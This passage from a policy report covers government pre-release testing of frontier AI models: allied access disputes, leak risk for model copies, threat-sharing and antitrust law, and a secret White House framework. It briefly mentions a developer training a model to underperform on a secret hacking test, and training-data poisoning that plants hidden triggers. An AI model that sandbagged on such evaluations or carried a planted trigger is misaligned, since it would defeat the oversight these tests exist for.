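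Congress could give the center some of this standing without the political risk. It could set the center's budget in law, give its director a fixed term, and require it to send findings to Congress and the White House at the same time. An official could then not change a result in secret.

### When Washington wanted to go first

When developers share models with several governments, those governments may also disagree about who should see them. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI, the British testing institute, until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the story to Politico, which cited an unnamed senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

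Some public evidence supports these accounts. Anthropic had not given its Mythos 5.1 model to UK AISI, and wrote in its announcement that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. OpenAI declined to comment, so what it did is less clear.

The American official gave two reasons. The United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and it wanted to go first "because they're American companies". The first reason is understandable, since any government would want to repair its own networks before others learn what a new model can break into. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so delaying access to protect American systems could leave British ones exposed for longer.

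On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision and American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, so the only evidence for the reversal is one newspaper's report. If it is accurate, the restriction lasted little more than two weeks after the public learned of it.

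Britain and the United States share some of their most secret intelligence, and the official did not question UK AISI's competence or discretion. The request seems to have been about priority. An ally can therefore be fully trustworthy and still lose access when another government wants to put its own interests first. British access is voluntary, so the British government had no legal way to insist on it, and its larger testing budget did not help.

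The quick reversal limited the damage, but British officials now know that one request from Washington can interrupt their work. They could respond by making access a legal requirement for selling models in Britain, as the EU has partly done. Developers might then face conflicting orders from two governments, which would be worse for them than a voluntary agreement they could postpone.

Releases also take longer when governments test a model one at a time. If the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU each wanted 30 days alone with a model, a developer would wait four months, compared with one month if they tested it together. But joint testing requires each government to accept that the others will learn of a flaw at the same time, which the White House was unwilling to do in September, even for Britain.

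### Could the model leak?

A developer can give a government access to a model in two main ways. It can let testers log in to the model on the developer's computers, which keeps the weights under the developer's control. But the developer's logs might then record every question, and staff who saw a list of questions about one nerve agent could infer what an intelligence agency is worried about. Alternatively, the developer can deliver a copy for the agency to run. The agency can then test in private, but the developer has to rely on the agency to keep the weights secure. Claude Gov was closer to the second arrangement, since Anthropic supplied the model to the Pentagon or its contractor and could not see what users typed.

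Governments, including their most secretive agencies, have failed to protect sensitive material. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on more than 21 million people. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Attackers used one of them to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. The NSA now leads the classified tests of the AI models that would be most useful to hackers.

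Developers have security problems too, as contractors showed when they used Anthropic's first Mythos model outside their assigned work. A spy might therefore find it easier to steal a model from its maker than from the NSA. But a government copy adds to the risk even if the government guards it better. Suppose that the developer has a 5% chance of losing a model in a given year and that each agency with a copy has a 2% chance. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

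1 − 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 6.9%

with one agency, and

1 − 0.95 × 0.98³ ≈ 10.6%

with three. These percentages are invented, but they show why a developer might trust each of three governments and still hesitate to send all of them a copy.

The US government has promised companies some protection. NSPM-11 gave defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to set up security partnerships with willing companies, including help with vetting staff. One aim is to stop "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

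These measures mostly protect a model while its developer holds it. The June order promised rules for copies in government hands, but those rules are part of the August framework, which remains unpublished. Companies that take part may have seen strict rules, but a company still deciding whether to take part could reasonably ask whether testers will delete the model afterwards, who can use it in the meantime, and who pays if it leaks.

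A developer might also ask to inspect the computers on which a government agency will keep its model. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for secret work, but nothing made public so far gives developers a similar right to vet an agency.

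## What secrecy and competition law allow each side to share

Even if a developer and an agency trusted each other completely, they could not tell each other everything. Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can take over a common industrial controller, a small computer that runs pumps and valves in water plants. The developer wants to warn the government, other developers and the public. Different rules limit each warning, and most of them exist for good reasons.

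### Telling the government

A company's warning to an agency may be short, but the agency will want proof, which could include transcripts, the engineers' prompts and some account of how they trained the model. A rival could learn a lot from that material. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the company's lawyers will want a confidentiality agreement before anyone sends the proof.

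The lawyers will also notice that the email is evidence of when the company knew of the danger. If criminals later use the model to contaminate a town's water, the town could cite the email to argue that the company released a product it knew was dangerous.

Once the agency has the file, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Agencies can withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision they no longer have to show that release would cause the company substantial competitive harm. Developers still worry about such requests. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* describes the confidentiality protections in the June 2026 order as critical for developers who want to keep details of their models from being released through FOIA.

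In practice, people who request records have more reason to complain than developers. The backlog of requests reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. A simple request to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days.

### What officials can tell the company

The agency may know that a foreign group has been practising on this type of controller. If it learned this from a spy, the information is classified, and officials can share it only with people who have a security clearance and need to know it. The engineer who could improve the model's safeguards may not have a clearance, and foreign citizens generally can't get one. A cleared manager might then have to ask the engineer for a change without explaining why.

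Intelligence agencies have a partial solution called a tear line. They put a report's secret details above the line and a summary for people without clearance below it. The summary might advise the company to block questions about this controller, without revealing who has been asking them. The company could act on that advice but couldn't judge how good the evidence was.

The rules are stricter for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about their design is restricted from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If a model accurately answered a question about warhead design, the developer's engineers might not be legally allowed to discuss the answer, so developers need the government's help to test whether their models can give such answers.

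*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields about how to make AI more secure. Its agenda includes sharing classified intelligence with developers and vetting staff in a way suited to AI companies. The experts ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second in importance, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Several of the paper's authors work for a firm that sells security assessments to developers, and the paper warns that some of its recommendations could bring the firm business. A call to share warnings is less open to suspicion of self-interest than a call for more audits.

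### How other industries pass on warnings

Banks, power companies and firms in other industries run information sharing and analysis centers, or ISACs, to warn one another about cyberattacks. President Bill Clinton called for such centers in 1998, and banks started one the following year.

When a bank notices a new kind of attack, its security staff send the center a description, usually without customers' details. They mark who may see it, from red (only the people who receive it) to clear (anyone). The center's analysts compare it with other reports and send members a warning, often without naming the bank. A second bank can then block the attack before it arrives. The centers can also pass warnings between their members and the government.

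Companies once feared that sharing this information could get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives those that follow its rules several protections:

- Nobody can successfully sue them for sharing details of a threat or a defence against it.
- Sharing these details with a competitor for security purposes doesn't violate antitrust law.
- The government can't release what they share in answer to a FOIA request.
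- Regulators generally can't use it to punish a company's lawful activities.

To get the protections, companies must first remove personal information that they know has nothing to do with the threat. The act doesn't require anyone to share.

The act also covers only threats to computer systems, an important limit for AI. The table applies the act's definitions to several things a developer might want to share. Some of the answers are uncertain because Congress wrote the definitions long before AI models could hack.

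| What the developer wants to share | Would the 2015 act protect it? |
|---|---|
| The flaw in the water controller | Yes, as a security vulnerability |
| The internet addresses of hackers who tried to steal the model | Yes |
| A jailbreak that criminals are using to attack computers | Probably, as a way of defeating a security control |
| The finding that the model is very good at hacking | Unclear, because it concerns no particular flaw or attack |
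| The finding that the model can help someone grow a pathogen | No, because the threat isn't to a computer system |
| The date on which the developer plans to release the model | No |

Even this limited protection may not last. The act has lapsed a handful of times in the last two years (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). A stopgap extends it until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the liability protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The Trump administration also wants a multi-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

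The dispute affects AI oversight because the clearinghouse for software flaws under Executive Order 14409 relies on the act's protections. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes a senior official admitting that without them "this effort is fundamentally challenged". If company lawyers have to check each month whether the law is still in force, they will probably advise sharing less.

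### Do companies use the protection?

Legal protection doesn't seem to be enough to make companies share. The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system through which companies and agencies exchange technical details of cyberattacks. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of details shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was fully in force. Part of the drop came from one federal agency that stopped contributing because of security concerns. In a 2020 report, the inspector general blamed the poor quality of the information partly on the small number of participants contributing to the system.

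These figures cover one government system and leave out the industry centers, private contracts and phone calls between people who know one another. Companies may have moved to channels they found more useful. But a member of any such scheme can benefit from others' warnings without sending its own. The legal protections make sharing less risky but give companies little reason to put staff time into it.

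### A center for AI

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) led by the Department of Homeland Security. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) also calls for the department to set one up, so that frontier developers and national security agencies can exchange intelligence about threats.

Their main concern is that someone could secretly tamper with a model, for example by planting poisoned text on public websites that developers use for training. They cite Anthropic research finding that just 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Developers often train on much of the same public text, so if one found the poisoned documents and told the others, they could all remove them before their next training runs.

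Removing names from reports would protect members of an AI center less than it protects the banks in theirs, because the AI center would have so few members. Those members would also want to share warnings about biological and chemical threats, which the 2015 act doesn't protect. The department could open a center without a new law, but Congress would probably have to widen the protections before companies used it to share warnings about anything other than hacking.

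In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws that could let someone get around a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems, and worrying new capabilities. In principle, the developer in the water example could use it to send its warning to the other five.

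Outsiders can't easily tell how much the Forum's members share, and the events of July 2026 are not encouraging. Anthropic began its search for break-ins only after OpenAI's public disclosure. Both companies belonged to the Forum, so either no earlier private warning reached Anthropic or the company didn't act on it. OpenAI may have been waiting until it understood what had happened, but such an agreement should allow members to share early, uncertain warnings.

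### What rivals may tell one another

Competition law is the main legal obstacle to developers warning each other. It bans agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses.

The developer can probably tell its rivals that models like theirs may be able to take over the water controller, and explain how to test for that ability. Courts usually weigh the harm from such an exchange against its benefits, and this one has an obvious benefit. The legal risk grows if the developer adds that it won't release its model until March, because rivals could use the date to plan their own launches. If the companies all agreed to wait until March, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell.

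In a lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making that kind of agreement. On 12 September, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. The subscribers argue that a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent other paying customers across the country.

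The subscribers object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

To win, the plaintiffs must show that the executives made an agreement. Four people can publicly endorse the same idea on the same day without promising one another anything, and Amodei's essay asked for the government's help. But a court could read the replies as acceptances of an offer. Even if the suit fails, lawyers at each developer may want to attend every safety meeting with a rival, and engineers may speak less freely.

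Amodei had expected the problem. He wrote in the essay that it would help if the US government mediated talks between developers, or at least enabled them, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both may be right about different kinds of talks. Two companies can compare methods for detecting jailbreaks today with little legal risk, but they would be rash to agree on a pause without some legal protection.

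### A waiver or guidance?

Companies have little official guidance on what they may discuss. In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on how competitors could work together. The Biden administration withdrew them at the end of its term because it thought they were no longer reliable. In February 2026 the two agencies asked for views on new guidance, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

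Several experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* want the agencies to restore safe harbours, which describe conduct that officials won't normally challenge. The main safe harbour in the old guidelines covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%. The leading developers' combined share is far higher, so they would need a safe harbour designed for them.

In November the Chamber asked antitrust experts specifically about AI for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Officials can issue guidance quickly and change it as they learn. They could publish examples, such as a permitted exchange about a jailbreak and a forbidden one about launch dates. An exemption might let companies present an ordinary deal to limit competition as a safety measure.

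However, guidance only describes what the government intends to do. It doesn't stop private customers from suing, as the four subscribers did in September. To protect a joint pause, companies would need an exemption from Congress or a government order imposing the same pause on all of them, which they could obey without making an agreement with their rivals.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for agency guidance followed by legislation. In April 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress gave such sharing legal protection at the end of 2015.

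Supervised talks also have a precedent. In 2020, during the pandemic, the US government used a procedure in the Defense Production Act to give antitrust protection to companies that coordinated supplies of medical equipment, and officials took part in their meetings. Amodei didn't think officials would need to take part in safety talks. Having officials present would make it harder for developers to discuss prices, but it might also make engineers more cautious.

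### Telling the public

The developer may have to wait longest to warn the public. If it announces that an AI model can take over the water controller, it tells attackers that the controller has a flaw worth finding. Security researchers usually give a manufacturer time, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it, but a small water utility may need years to replace its controllers.

While a warning is secret, the public depends on people who can't disclose everything they know. The US testing center has stopped publishing its reports, and assessors inside the companies have to let the companies remove confidential details. If individual warnings must stay secret, the public could at least know the rules officials and companies follow in handling them, but in the United States it mostly doesn't.

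### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models by its deadline of 1 August 2026, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. The June order classifies the hacking test and its threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the White House would not share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

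Some details leaked after officials went over the framework with companies on 4 August. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. During the government's review, which can last 30 days, the models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. These rules cover some of what a developer would want to know before handing over a copy. But the framework does not clearly define a "state-of-the-art" model or a "national security risk", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of the same day.

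Even the companies at the meeting couldn't copy or photograph the document, so they have been relying on memory. This secrecy makes the framework harder to follow, because two companies may remember the same rule differently. In another *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, one person told Axios that the definition of a covered model was like the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The final text also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

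Companies that weren't invited to comment know even less. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while open-source developers were largely left out. A start-up that hopes to build a covered model next year can't prepare to follow the rules because it hasn't seen them.

### The lawsuit over the framework

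Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the White House's framework for reviewing AI before release on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September. It argued that businesses, outside evaluators and California's legislators had to make decisions without knowing the federal rules. It narrowed its request in September, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

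| What the government withheld | Length | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, the 2015 information-sharing act and internal deliberations |
| A May draft of an executive order on AI security, which discusses the legal authority behind the framework | 7 pages | Presidential and legal privilege |
| 28 messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 act and confidential business information |

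The messages show that some of the secrecy protects the developers. Officials chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that developers had sent them, and a rival would like to see those lists. Congress passed the 2015 act so that companies would share attack details, but the government also used it to help keep its own rules from the public.

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so a judge may want to know when officials classified a framework that company staff had already read at a White House meeting. No court had ruled on the refusal by early November.

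### The case for secrecy

Officials have defended the secrecy on grounds of national security and because the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Both reasons have some merit. Spies could use a list of trusted partners to identify organisations that might have an unreleased model and weaker security than its developer. A developer that knew exactly what the hacking test contained could train its model to do badly on it. Officials may also be more willing to correct a bad rule if they haven't defended it in public.

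These reasons support keeping parts of the framework secret, but they hardly explain why a company can't read how to apply. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

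The first Trump administration found a better balance for a similar problem. When American agencies discover a flaw in software, they have to decide whether to tell its maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. In November 2017 the White House published the rules for these decisions, including which agencies take part and what they must consider. The decisions stayed classified, so outsiders still couldn't check them, but they could debate whether the right agencies were taking part.

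The White House could do the same for the AI framework by publishing how a developer applies, who decides, what makes an organisation eligible as a trusted partner, and how many models officials have reviewed. The test questions, the partners' names and the flaws could stay secret, and members of Congress with access to the classified material could check whether officials followed the published rules.

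### Whom does the public trust?

Public trust matters because people who can't see the evidence have to rely on those who can. The Pew Research Center, in two surveys, and Gallup, in one, asked about this trust in different ways.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 American adults | How much confidence do you have in the US government to regulate AI effectively? | 62% had little or none |
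| Pew, August 2024 | The same adults | How much confidence do you have in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly? | 59% had little or none |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | More than 3,000 American adults | Who should test AI systems for safety? (More than one answer allowed) | About seven in ten chose independent experts, about half chose the government, and fewer chose the companies |
| Pew, spring 2025 | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, including about 3,600 Americans | Do you trust your own country to regulate AI effectively? | Among Americans, 44% did and 47% did not |

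The questions are paraphrased, and the differences in their wording matter because someone can have little confidence that the government will regulate AI well and still prefer it to the companies. The two Pew results about government don't establish that trust rose, since the questions differed and a new president took office in between.

All three surveys came before the break-ins of 2026 and the unpublished framework, so they don't measure how Americans reacted to either. They suggest that many people would be wary of rules that only officials and companies could see. Gallup's result also gives governments a practical reason to let independent assessors read the framework, even if they can't publish it in full.
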